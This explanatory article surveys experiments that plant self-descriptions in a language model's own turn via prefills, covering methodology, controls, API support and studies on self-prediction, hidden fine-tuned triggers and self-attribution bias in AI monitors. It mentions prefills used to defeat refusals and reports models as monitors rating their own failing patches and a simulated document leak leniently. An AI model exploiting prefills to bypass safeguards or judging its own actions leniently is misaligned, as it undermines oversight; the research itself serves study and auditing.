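# Planting self-descriptions in a language model's own turn to measure their effect on its behavior

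## What the experiment does and what question it answers

In a planted self-description experiment, the experimenter writes a sentence such as "I am a careful assistant" into a language model's side of a conversation, as though the model had produced it, and then sets a task. The experimenter repeats the task with a different sentence in the same place and compares the results. Chatbots constantly describe their honesty, their limits and the rules they follow, and users and safety researchers would like to know how far to rely on these descriptions. The experiment addresses one part of that question by testing whether a model's statement about itself affects what the model does next.

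### One running transcript

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, or word fragment, that could come next. In symbols, it computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of token number t given all the tokens before it. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this hundreds of times for a long reply. Training a model on conversations changes which continuations are likely but not this procedure. The "critical insight" in *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a popular software library for open models, is that all such models "continue a sequence of tokens".

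A conversation therefore has to be turned into a single text before the model can process it. Special markers show where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. In an example from Hugging Face, a greeting, a reply and a follow-up question become one string that ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The text the model generates next is the assistant's new message.

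That string also includes the model's own earlier replies, so when the model writes its fifth reply, it conditions on the first four as well. This influence of a model's earlier turns on its later output is called self-conditioning.

The text a language model receives contains no proof of who wrote the assistant's turns. The interface to Anthropic's Claude models keeps no memory between requests by default, so a developer's program sends the whole conversation again each time it needs a reply. The developer can write the assistant's earlier turns by hand, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains: "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude." The model processes the inserted words as it would its own, and can detect their origin only from the wording or formatting, which models sometimes do. Researchers call text on-policy when the model sampled it in that context, and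 off-policy when someone else wrote or altered it.

### Prefills and planted statements

A prefill is text that the experimenter writes into the assistant's side of a conversation, which the model then treats as already said. Suppose the user's first turn asks the assistant to describe how it works, and the experimenter fills in the reply "I am a careful assistant." The user's second turn lists twelve expense claims, one of which appears twice, and asks for the total. The model generates the next turn itself, and the experimenter records whether it points out the duplicate. In a second set of runs, the only change is that the prefill reads "quick" instead of "careful."

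Both sentences are self-descriptions, which are first-person statements about the speaker's traits, rules, abilities, intentions or nature. A planted self-description is counterfactual if it differs from what the model generates about itself, or from how it behaves, without planted text.

Anthropic uses the word "prefill" only for an assistant message at the end of a request, which the model continues from where it stops. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) use it more broadly in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They planted text inside the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, and as a complete earlier turn like the one in the expenses example. Their text expressed preferences, such as liking blockbuster games more than indie games, and was not self-description in the sense above. The broader meaning suits this experiment because a self-description can go in any of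 those places, but the distinction still matters in practice because some companies allow one placement and block another.

Some prefills in vendors' tutorials come close to self-descriptions. In Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases*, a user writes "Hi there!", the developer plants "I'm kind", and the model continues with "and new here, so please bear with me". In Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the planted text is a statement that the assistant has no favorite color but would pick green, and the model supplies the reason. These examples show very little about how self-descriptions affect behavior, because the model has to finish the sentence somehow, and anyone would predict a friendly ending to one that begins "I'm kind". The experiment looks for an effect that is harder to get, a change in how the model does a later task that it could do the same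 way whatever the assistant had said about itself.

### Two views of a model's account of itself

On one view, a model's account of itself is only a surface narrative. Developers train chat models to answer questions about themselves in an approved way, and their training text is full of assistants, real and fictional, who call themselves careful and helpful. "I am a careful assistant" would then be a well-rehearsed answer to a particular kind of question, while a task such as adding up expense claims would draw on other things the model has learned. If so, changing the self-description should not change the sums.

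The rival view, which starts from the same training text, is that the statement affects the model's later behavior. In human writing, people who describe themselves as careful tend to check their figures later on. A model that has learned to predict such writing has learned that link too, so a self-description in the transcript is evidence about what sort of speaker is producing it, and the later tokens will tend to fit that speaker. Including the statement therefore helps make the description accurate, even if it wasn't beforehand.

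Both sides can accept that the model conditions on the planted words, since it conditions on everything in its context. They disagree about whether the words affect its behavior. If the self-description is surface narrative, the model should catch the duplicate claim equally often under "careful" and "quick". If it has behavioral force, the model should catch the duplicate more often under "careful". The result could also be mixed. The planted sentence might make replies *sound* careful, with more hedging and more talk of double-checking, while the model misses the duplicate just as often. That would mostly favor the first view, but an experimenter who scored only tone would mistake it for support for the second.

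### Why natural self-reports cannot settle it

An easier approach is to have models describe themselves and then check whether the ones that claim to be careful act carefully. Researchers do this both within one session and across separate ones, and it is a reasonable way to find out whether self-reports predict behavior. But it cannot show that the self-report influences the behavior, because one underlying disposition may produce both.

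An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Half of a model's conversations open with talk of an upcoming audit, which makes the model more cautious. In those conversations, it describes itself as careful 90% of the time and catches the duplicate 80% of the time. In the other half, the figures are 10% and 20%. The self-description is assumed to have no effect. Among the conversations where the model describes itself as careful, nine in ten are audit conversations, so the catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Among the rest, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. The catch rates differ by 48 percentage points even though the self-description has no effect.

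If the experimenter instead chooses the statement by coin flip and plants it, audit conversations receive "careful" half the time, like all the others. The two groups then contain the same mix of conversations, and the catch rate is 50% in each. This removes the false effect, but a real effect of the statement would still appear as a difference between the groups.

Comparisons between different models have the same problem. In these comparisons, the disposition is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a developer who trains a model to be cautious has probably also trained it to describe itself as cautious.

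One kind of natural variation avoids this problem. If an experimenter runs a single model many times from an identical transcript and asks only for a short self-description, the answers differ only because of random sampling, which works as well as assigning the self-descriptions by coin flip. But if the model calls itself careful in 99 runs out of 100, there is almost nothing to compare those runs with, and it may never generate "I have no restrictions" at all. Planting lets the experimenter test statements that the model rarely or never produces.

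### The quantity the experiment estimates

The result is a difference between two probabilities:

P(behavior | task, statement A) − P(behavior | task, statement B)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the probability of the behavior when the transcript contains the task and statement A, and the second is the probability when statement B replaces A. If the model catches the duplicate in 130 of 200 runs under "I am a careful assistant" and in 100 of 200 under "I am a quick assistant", the estimate is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Because the experimenter, not the model, picked the statement, this difference estimates the effect of changing the statement, subject to sampling error.

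This experiment is easier to run on a language model than on a person, who can't retake a test as if they had never called themselves careful. If the service keeps no memory between requests, each run starts from the same weights, so researchers can repeat every task under both statements as often as their budget allows.

The meaning of the 15 points depends on the choice of B. Comparing "careful" with "quick" measures something different from comparing it with a neutral remark or an empty turn. The word "careful" might also have had the same effect in the user's message, in which case the effect would be real but would have nothing to do with self-description. Separating these explanations requires further conditions.

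### How the design differs from its neighbors

The most similar method is to use a system prompt, a message outside the exchange between user and assistant. Mistral describes it as setting "the behavior and context" for the assistant, including its personality. A model that checks its figures after the system prompt "You are a careful assistant" has followed an instruction. A planted "I am a careful assistant" is not an instruction, so any change in behavior has to come from the model continuing in line with its apparent earlier words. Anthropic notes that a system prompt cannot ensure how a response starts, whereas a prefill fixes the opening words.

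Real uses often blur this distinction. One demonstration in Mistral's tutorial takes a safety instruction from the system prompt and plants a first-person version at the start of the model's reply, beginning "I will answer with care, respect, and truth." Mistral presents this as a much stronger safeguard than the system prompt alone. The planted text is close to a self-description, and the claimed effect is the kind the second view predicts. But the demonstration is weak evidence because the planted text also contains plain commands, the system prompt stays in place, and the demonstration uses only one request, with no count of successes and failures.

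In a self-description experiment, the model still speaks as the assistant, and the planted statement is about that assistant. This differs from a role-play request, in which someone asks the model to perform a character and everyone involved knows that it is a performance. A Mistral tutorial first tried role-play without a request, planting only "Shakespeare:" at the start of the reply. The results were inconsistent, and the model sometimes wrote entire dialogues, so the tutorial adds an instruction that opens "Let's roleplay."

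A prefill leaves the model's weights unchanged and affects only the transcript it appears in, whereas fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. Fine-tuning a model to call itself careful would also bring back the common-cause problem, because the same training could change both how the model describes itself and how careful it is.

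### Which models accept prefills in late 2026

Anthropic used to recommend prefills for several purposes, including keeping a character consistent in role-play, but older guides are now misleading because its interface accepts an assistant message in final position only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models. Anthropic says all other models return an error. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on November 30, 2026 and Claude Opus 4.5 will retire on January 22, 2027, which leaves Claude Haiku 4.5 (Amazon's and Google's own platforms keep separate schedules). Wang and colleagues examined Opus 4.5 most closely, so that part of their work will soon be difficult to repeat.

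The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because it comes from a developer forum, not official documentation. According to a reply in the thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, the service always starts a new assistant message instead of continuing the last one.

Other providers still offer the feature. Mistral has a setting for it, and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* includes it in beta, letting developers supply the start of both the model's reasoning and its answer. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can do the same on their own hardware. Hugging Face's library has an option that removes the end-of-message marker so that the model continues the planted text. Huawei Cloud and some other cloud hosts provide an equivalent. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that supported their methods through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to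 many companies' models. People also use prefills to defeat refusals, and Wang and colleagues describe this weakness as widespread.

This experiment can still be run despite the restrictions. Experimenters can still write a complete earlier turn, like the one in the expenses example, for the newest Claude models, and Wang and colleagues gave ready-made assistant turns to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that the model produced in a later turn. An experimenter can therefore no longer let a long conversation unfold, change one sentence near the beginning, and keep the rest intact. Short transcripts written from scratch avoid the problem because they contain no such reasoning.

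## Choosing the self-description and where to place it

The wording of a planted sentence determines which tasks can test it. For example, "I am careful" implies that the model will check figures, so a list of expense claims is a fair test. The same list couldn't test "I am a language model", which implies nothing about expense claims. The experimenter therefore has to choose the statement, its opposite and the later task together.

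### Five kinds of statement

| Kind | Statement | Opposite or rival | Later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | "I am careful with figures." | "I am careless with figures." | Total a list of expenses that contains a duplicate |
| Rule | "I have no restrictions on topics." | "I have strict restrictions on topics." | Answer a harmless question on a sensitive subject |
| Ability | "I can multiply large numbers reliably." | "I cannot multiply large numbers reliably." | Multiply two large numbers with a calculator available |
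| Intention | "I will check this list for duplicates." | "I will not check this list for duplicates." | Total that list |
| Nature | "I am these weights." | "I am this conversation." | Approve or reject a plan to delete the weights |

Traits apply to the widest range of tasks, but what they imply is often debatable. An intention has the reverse problem because it practically names the outcome. If a model says it will check for duplicates and then does, it has carried out a plan, which is weak evidence that general self-descriptions affect behavior. A claim of ability can't make the model better at arithmetic, so the test should measure whether the model uses a calculator.

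Self-descriptions about rules are the hardest kind to interpret. Developers train models heavily on what they may discuss, so a model that ignores a planted "I have no restrictions" may be doing so because of that training, regardless of how strongly self-descriptions usually affect it. Wang and colleagues kept politics, ethics and AI safety out of their planted preferences for a similar reason. If a model backs away from a planted statement about taking over the world, the experimenter can't tell whether it noticed the tampering or refused harmful content. An experimenter new to the method should start with mundane statements.

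Claims about the model's nature need careful wording. The best example is a fine-tuning study, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), which trained five open-weight models on question-and-answer pairs that defined "I" as the model's weights, the running process, the model family, the goal or the preferences, depending on the version. Hao and Ho removed any training text that stated or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgment, and had a separate model review every pair. The models trained to identify with their weights then rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than models without this fine-tuning. The result does not show that a prefill would do the same, but the filter is still worth copying, because a planted "I am these weights and I want to keep them" would already answer the later question.

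Claims about identity are useful because the experimenter knows whether they are false. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), the researchers told GPT that it was Gemini to test whether a model's favorable associations with its own name would shift to the false identity. They put this claim in a prompt, so it came to the model from someone else. A prefill version would put "I am Gemini" in GPT's own turn.

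### Matching the two statements

Ideally, the two versions of the transcript differ only in the claim. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, achieved the smallest possible difference, using planted answers rather than self-descriptions. Armstrong asked the model a question such as whether chess is a sport, planted "Yes" or "No" as its reply, and then asked a different question about chess. Armstrong verified that the two conversations in every pair were identical up to the planted answer and differed in exactly one token. Any difference in the model's later computation must therefore start at that token.

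Opposite self-descriptions rarely differ only in meaning. "Careful" and "careless" may split into different numbers of tokens, which an experimenter can check with the model's tokenizer. A worse problem is that assistants in the training text seldom call themselves careless, so the transcript with "careless" is also more unusual. "Quick" is less unusual but isn't really the opposite of "careful". Testing two or three opposites shows whether the result depends on one odd word.

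Both statements should also run on the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier batch by chance. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), a study of simulated users, tested personality descriptions along with opposites such as low extraversion. It ran the opposites and two neutral descriptions on the same 134 set-ups for each combination of models.

The length of a self-description matters, so its effect needs to be compared with that of other text of the same length. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, had ten models write descriptions of themselves and measured how the descriptions affected 110 either-or choices. The descriptions went into the system prompt or the user's message, so they were not prefills. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical choice probabilities, a fresh copy of a model scored 0.979 against the model's earlier choices, and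 0.918 after reading the model's self-description. Unrelated prose of the same nominal length, on subjects such as ocean currents, shifted the choices by only modestly less. If the researchers had compared the self-description only with an empty prompt, they would have attributed to it a shift that almost any text produces.

The lengths are nominal because models are poor at writing to a target length. In one of the study's conditions, descriptions with a 500-word target were between 330 and 485 words long. Experimenters should count the tokens in the finished text and trim the longer version.

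A single pair of sentences still tests only one wording of the claim. If "I am careful with figures" raises the catch rate and "I take care over figures" does not, the effect comes from the particular wording. An experimenter can reduce the influence of any one phrase by writing perhaps ten versions of the sentence, each with its matched opposite, and averaging the results. Babu and colleagues had another model reword the self-descriptions for this purpose. Rewording did not change their main result, which was that the descriptions did not, on average, help a different model reproduce the author's choices.

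Finally, a reader other than the experimenter should confirm that the text makes the intended claim. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 which preference each planted passage leaned toward and dropped the passages it misread. This check is needed for a paragraph, though almost unnecessary for a one-line self-description.

### Contrary to what the model says, or to what it does

The two senses of "counterfactual", contrary to the model's account of itself and contrary to its behavior, would coincide if models described themselves accurately.

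*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found almost no correlation between how models predict they will behave and how they do behave. The study tested twelve entries from six labs, counting a model with and without reasoning as two, on nine behavioral evaluations, including sycophancy, demographic bias, reward hacking and lying under pressure. For each situation, it measured how often the model behaved in a certain way and asked the model to predict that rate. The correlation between prediction and behavior was +0.04, rising to +0.24 when the model could read the exact test questions. The model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated better with its own behavior, at +0.28, and the average of what *other* models predicted about themselves reached +0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's self-report is mostly a theory of AI assistants in general.

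Their sycophancy test on Llama-3.3-70B shows the consequence for planting. The test measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, separately for each academic subject. The model predicted 0% for every subject, although its real rate varied between them. Consider two sentences that an experimenter could plant in this model:

- "I sometimes give up correct answers when users object." This contradicts the model's account of itself and fits its behavior.
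- "I never give up correct answers when users object." This fits the model's account of itself and contradicts its behavior.

An experimenter who wants a "counterfactual" statement could defend either "sometimes" or "never". The "sometimes" version tests whether the model caves more often after admitting to the habit, while the "never" version tests whether stating the model's usual claim in its own turn makes that claim truer. A practical advantage of "never" is that the claim itself shouldn't seem foreign, since the model would generate much the same sentence unprompted.

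The correlations measure whether a model can predict *in which situations* it will give in, and a model could get that wrong while being right about its overall tendency. For a general statement like "I am careful", the predicted rates are more relevant. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower than the rate they gave for AI agents in general (on a scale from 0 to 1). Their self-reported rates were also lower than their measured rates, by 0.42 on a test of misuse under pressure. As a rule of thumb, flattering statements are more likely to contradict a model's behavior, and unflattering ones are more likely to contradict its self-report.

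### The model's account depends on the question

A model's account of itself can change with how it is asked. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked OLMo 2, a small open model with one billion parameters, about consciousness in several ways and sampled 25 answers to each version. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, the model said no 23 times. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with details such as walks by the river and birdsong.

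A planted "I am conscious" would therefore be counterfactual relative to the plain question and quite ordinary relative to the one about guidelines.

Removing the chat template, the markers hidden from users that show whose turn it is, had the largest effect. When Šekrst ran the same items without it, answers in which the model referred to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Claims to be conscious in response to direct questions rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. Most of the trained self-description seems to depend on the markers for the assistant's turn.

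This model is tiny by current standards and received much less training in how to describe itself than a commercial assistant does. Larger models may describe themselves more consistently, but leading questions can still sway them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, and both readily answered Claude 2.0.

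Whether a statement is counterfactual depends on the question, system prompt and template. The experimenter should record the baseline in the same format as the planted runs, and report the question along with the answer.

### Establishing a stable baseline

A planted sentence can contradict a model's description of itself only if that description stays the same when the question is reworded. Wang and colleagues therefore discarded unstable items before they planted anything. They had GPT-5 write 3,000 either-or questions about everyday preferences, such as tea or coffee, then removed near-duplicates and added a few new questions, which left 1,527. GPT-5 then wrote seven paraphrases of each question, all worded to force a choice, and the model under test answered them. GPT-5 classified each answer by its final choice, and Wang and colleagues kept a question only if all seven answers picked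 the same option.

If a model chose by coin flip, an item would pass this filter with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64, so about 24 of the 1,527 items would pass by luck. If it favored one option 90% of the time, an item would pass with probability of about 0.9⁷, or 48%. The filter removes nearly all items that the model answers at random, but it doesn't guarantee that the model always gives the same answer on the rest. Some of what looks like an effect of planting could still be ordinary variation, and running the remaining items again without planting would show how much.

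The filter also discards many items, leaving 673 for Gemini 3 Flash and only 346 for DeepSeek V3. Wang and colleagues excluded any model with fewer than 327, the smallest number at which their test would have a 95% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from 50%. Each of the eight remaining models had its own set of items, so comparisons between models are loose. The preferences that passed the filter are the firmest ones and presumably the hardest to shift, so the results may understate how easily planted text moves a model when it has no settled answer.

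Paraphrasing does not address instability from option order, since a model may favor whichever option comes first. Babu and colleagues tried 200 candidate questions on six models with the options in both orders, and dropped 90 because the order changed the majority choice for too many of the models. Llama 3.1 8B switched its choice 78% of the time.

For self-descriptions, an adapted procedure might run as follows:

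1. Write a question that the planned statement would answer, such as "Are you careful or careless with figures?", and seven paraphrases. Prepare each paraphrase in both option orders.
2. Put all fourteen to the model in the format of the planned experiment, with nothing planted. Keep the trait only if every answer agrees.
3. Run the later task many times with nothing planted, and record how often the behavior occurs.
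4. Label each statement twice, once against the answers from step 2 and once against the rate from step 3.

After step 3, the experimenter often has to redesign the task. If the model catches the duplicate expense in 200 runs out of 200, "I am careful" can't raise the catch rate. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases where behavior barely varied, which removed several frontier models from their agentic tests. Making the list longer or the duplicate less obvious usually lowers the rate enough that it can move in either direction.

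### Three places to put the statement

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 noticed and resisted planted preferences at different rates in the three positions, so a result from one position may not hold in another.

The planted text can be **a reply cut off mid-sentence**, about 25 words that open the model's answer and commit to a position. The model continues from there. A self-description version might read "I'm careful with figures, so before I give you the total I". This placement tests whether the model continues a course it appears to have begun, but it has the same weakness as the "I'm kind" example, because almost any sensible ending mentions checking something. Ending the planted text with a full stop after "figures" makes that ending less likely but makes the opening less natural.

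Placing the self-description in a cut-off reply also depends on software that continues the text. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider with fragments like "The two best fruits in my opinion are apples and", and only 23 continued the sentence properly on all three probes. Others started over or repeated the opening. Some tools now hide this failure. Agno, a framework for building AI agents, automatically adds a user message when a conversation for a newer Claude model ends with an assistant turn (*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026). An experimenter who didn't know this would think they were testing a cut-off reply when the model had received a finished turn.

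The planted text can be **a completed earlier turn**, meaning a whole reply of a few sentences followed by a user message. The model then begins a new turn with none of its text prewritten. This tests whether the statement has any influence after the sentence containing it ends, which is much closer to what people want to know about self-descriptions. Armstrong's one-token answers were in the same position.

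In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the user's follow-up always asked for one final answer to the original question. This suited their purpose but gave the model an obvious chance to reconsider. In a self-description experiment, the follow-up should be the task itself, because asking "So are you careful?" would only test whether the model repeats itself. Placing the self-description in an assistant turn before the user's follow-up is the sensible default, since the newest closed models still accept this placement.

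**Text inside the reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues planted a few sentences of reasoning that favored one option and broke off mid-sentence, then let the model finish reasoning and answer. Planting a self-description there, such as "I'm careful with figures", tests whether it affects the answer, which may never mention it.

For closed models that did not accept planted reasoning, Wang and colleagues started the visible reply with a tag labeled "thinking" and put the planted text after it. They acknowledge that this isn't equivalent to native hidden reasoning, which is a separate mode and was switched off in these runs. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* states that prefilling does not work with extended thinking, the company's name for that mode. The model therefore received the start of an ordinary answer that looked like reasoning.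 Developers train models to use the native channel in particular ways, and a typed tag may not trigger the same behavior. Šekrst's result with the chat template gives some reason for concern, because removing the proper markers changed the model's account of itself more than any rewording did. Findings from visible tags are therefore best treated as findings about an unusual kind of partial reply.

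A model with open weights avoids the problem because the experimenter can write directly into its native reasoning section. Closed models increasingly prevent this kind of editing. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, returns an error for edited conversations. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, developers can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped instead of getting an error. The edited conversation can then continue, but a fair comparison would have to drop the same reasoning from the unedited version.

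### Prefills that draw out a disclosure

Some prefills look like planted self-descriptions but have a different purpose. Safety researchers sometimes plant the *beginning* of a confession and let the model supply the content. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used 37 such openings, including "Yes. A quirk worth flagging is that every so often I", on models with hidden habits from fine-tuning, such as switching to French whenever a message contained a secret trigger. *AuditBench* (2026) gives AI agents that investigate other models a tool for doing the same thing. The agent chooses the first words of the target model's reply, and the tool returns those words followed by the target's continuation.

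In a self-description experiment, the researcher knows what the planted sentence claims and measures what the model does afterward. With a disclosure prefill, the researcher doesn't know the claim in advance and compares it with the model's actual behavior. Scoring must therefore exclude the planted words, which the AuditBench tool returns joined to the model's own.

A disclosure prefill also presupposes that the model has something to disclose. After "Yes. A quirk worth flagging is", a model with no quirks is pushed to invent one. Kutsyk and Zieliński used these openings mainly to train an add-on that makes a model report its habits, and they left them out of the main evaluation. Even so, 29% of the responses from models with the add-on described a distinctive behavior that did not match the real one, compared with 59% for an earlier add-on. These figures reflect the add-ons rather than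 the effect of a prefill alone, but they show that models pushed to disclose a habit often report the wrong one. Kutsyk and Zieliński included a model with no hidden behavior for comparison, and any experiment that uses disclosure prefills needs one too.

The two uses can also interfere with each other. Suppose the model completes the opening with "reply in French", and the auditor then tests for French in the same conversation. The transcript now contains a first-person statement about replying in French, so a French reply might come from the hidden habit or from the statement. The auditor should run that test in a fresh conversation.

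## Control conditions that isolate the effect of self-description

Suppose the model catches the duplicate expense more often after "I am careful with figures" than after "I am careless with figures." The planted text made a difference, but perhaps not because it reads as a self-description. The first sentence also contains the word "careful", sounds a little like an instruction and sits close to the task. Any of these could raise the catch rate, so each needs its own control.

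| Rival explanation | Control condition | Example | Result that favors the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any planted text has this effect | Neutral text of equal length in the assistant's turn | "The office is open until six." | The catch rate is as high as under "careful" |
| The word "careful" prompts careful work | Same vocabulary in the assistant's turn, with no claim about the speaker | "Auditors are careful with figures." | "Careful" and "careless" versions differ just as much |
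| The model treats the statement as an instruction | Same content in the system prompt | "You are careful with figures." | The planted statement works only in models where the system prompt works |
| The model is continuing nearby wording | An unrelated task before the expenses | Converting 40 miles to kilometers | The difference disappears |
| The model has switched to another character | Unrelated questions, or a measurement of the model's internal state | "What is your name?" | These change too |
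| The content matters, whoever the source is | Attribution control | "The assistant is careful with figures" in the user's turn | The difference is as large as in the assistant's turn |

Researchers should use several versions of the neutral text, since one odd sentence could itself change the model's behavior. The neutral-text control is worth including because, in the study by Babu and colleagues, unrelated prose shifted a model's choices nearly as much as the self-description did.

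The vocabulary control should be a pair of sentences. If "Auditors are careful with figures" and "Auditors are careless with figures" produce the same difference in behavior as the two self-descriptions, the claim about the speaker adds nothing to the effect. A sentence like "I check every total twice" is harder to control for because it effectively contains an instruction for the task.

If there is an intervening task, the experimenter should write the assistant's reply to it and use the same reply in both versions. If the model wrote the reply, the word "careless" might lead it to convert miles to kilometers sloppily, and that mistake might then affect the expenses. Even with a fixed reply, a difference that disappears after the intervening task is ambiguous, because a real but short-lived effect of self-description would disappear too. Repeating the test with one, three and ten intervening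 turns would at least show how quickly the effect fades.

### Changing the supposed source

An attribution control keeps the content of a statement and changes only its supposed source. The most useful evidence on this comes from planted moral positions, not self-descriptions. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a hospital bed first. (This is a different Wang from the one in Wang and colleagues, who studied whether models recognize foreign text in their own turns.)

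Each model first answered a dilemma on a scale from 1, a strong preference for one option, to 7, a strong preference for the other. For most models, Wang and Koch recorded the probability of each digit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose digit probabilities are not available, they sampled 20 answers. They then presented the dilemma again with a line that attributed to the model a position it had not favored, such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." In other versions, the line attributed the same answer to the user or to another AI assistant. They counted the position as adopted if it now had a higher probability than the model's original favorite.

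| Model | Adopted as its own earlier answer | Adopted as the user's | Adopted as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

The gap between "your answer" and "another AI's answer" is 74 percentage points in GPT-4o but 5 in GPT-5.4. Wang and Koch call the first three models older and the other five newer, and note that the weaker effect in the newer models fits with developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy. The age labels are loose, since Wang and Koch place Phi-4 with the older models elsewhere in the paper. Among the newer five, Qwen-3.7-Max still has a gap of 27 points.

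Some of the contrast may come from which positions each model was tested on. The trial counts imply that GPT-5.4 was tested on all six alternatives to its favorite answer in every dilemma, including ones to which it had given almost no probability. GPT-4o was tested on only two or three per dilemma, each of which it had given at least a small probability. Most models adopted distant positions less readily, so GPT-5.4 probably had the harder test. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-4 was also tested on only two or three alternatives per dilemma, and its adoption rate was only 18%.

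Wang and Koch ran a smaller test, on 20 dilemmas and four models, to find which words were responsible. They included or removed "Note that" and "your" separately. Across the four models, removing "your" lowered adoption significantly, while removing only "Note that" did not. The pattern was clearest in Qwen-3.7-Max, which adopted the position in 33% of trials with both phrases, 36% with "your" alone and 10% with neither. The wording made little difference for the two GPT-5.4 models. GPT-4o fell from 81% with both phrases to 24% with "your" alone, but that comparison is unreliable because the 81% comes from only 31 trials. The version with neither phrase had 120 trials, so the 31 must have left out some positions.

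Wang and Koch also tested whether adopted positions survived a counterargument. A second prompt repeated the line about the earlier answer and added an argument for the model's original favorite. Seven of the models each still favored the planted position in 26% to 47% of the trials where they had adopted it, and Qwen-2.5 did so in 86%. The supposed source no longer made a difference after the counterargument. GPT-4o, for example, kept about 24% of the positions whether the prompt attributed them to GPT-4o itself, the user or another AI.

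Wang and Koch compare this persistence to the way people defend a position because they have taken it. The design doesn't really support the comparison. The second prompt was a separate request that did not include the model's first response, so the model had no commitment of its own to defend. That prompt repeated the line from the first and added an argument against it.

Their experiment on framing is more useful for the system-prompt control. It presented the position as the model's earlier answer, as an instruction to consider that position, or as something "some people" had suggested. GPT-4o adopted the position in 90%, 76% and 29% of trials respectively, and GPT-5.4 in 12%, 85% and 7%. All five newer models responded more to the instruction than to the supposed earlier answer. A planted self-description should therefore have a strong effect on a model like GPT-5.4 if it works as a disguised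 instruction, and a weak effect if it works like a report of what the model once said. Testing both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 would be more informative than testing either alone.

In all these trials, the position appeared in the user's message. Wang and Koch told the model that it had given a certain answer, but never wrote that answer into the assistant's turn. Their results therefore concern explicit attribution and may not carry over to prefills.

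### Changing the turn that contains the text

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, moved text between turns. They tested ten models as monitors, which judge whether an action is correct or safe, and used three arrangements:

- In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, and the model rated it.
- In the previous-turn version, the action appeared as a completed assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating.
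- In the same-turn version, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each one was to be correct. Khullar and colleagues ran each patch against the project's tests to find out whether it worked. They summarized the ratings with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every working patch was rated above every failing one.

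GPT-5 scored 0.99 at rating its own patches when they appeared in the user's turn, 0.92 when they appeared in a previous assistant turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in one reply. The score fell mainly because GPT-5 gave higher ratings to patches that failed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 at rating GPT-5's patches even when they appeared in Claude's own turn.

So the bias in the code test appeared only when the model had written the text and the text was in its own turn. The researchers shared a comparison across models in the discussion under *Self-Attribution Bias*, their post about the paper on the forum LessWrong. In it, models showed very little leniency toward their own code when that code appeared in the user's turn.

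This is discouraging for planted self-descriptions, because the experimenter writes them. But placement sometimes mattered even for text the model had not written. Khullar and colleagues found meaningful shifts in risk ratings on a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, many involving phishing emails, even though the tested models had generated none of the actions. The effects were weaker and less consistent across models for planted essays and multiple-choice answers.

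In a simulation where Claude Opus 4 could leak confidential documents by email, it sometimes rated a leak's risk as 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Across the computer-use tests, reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

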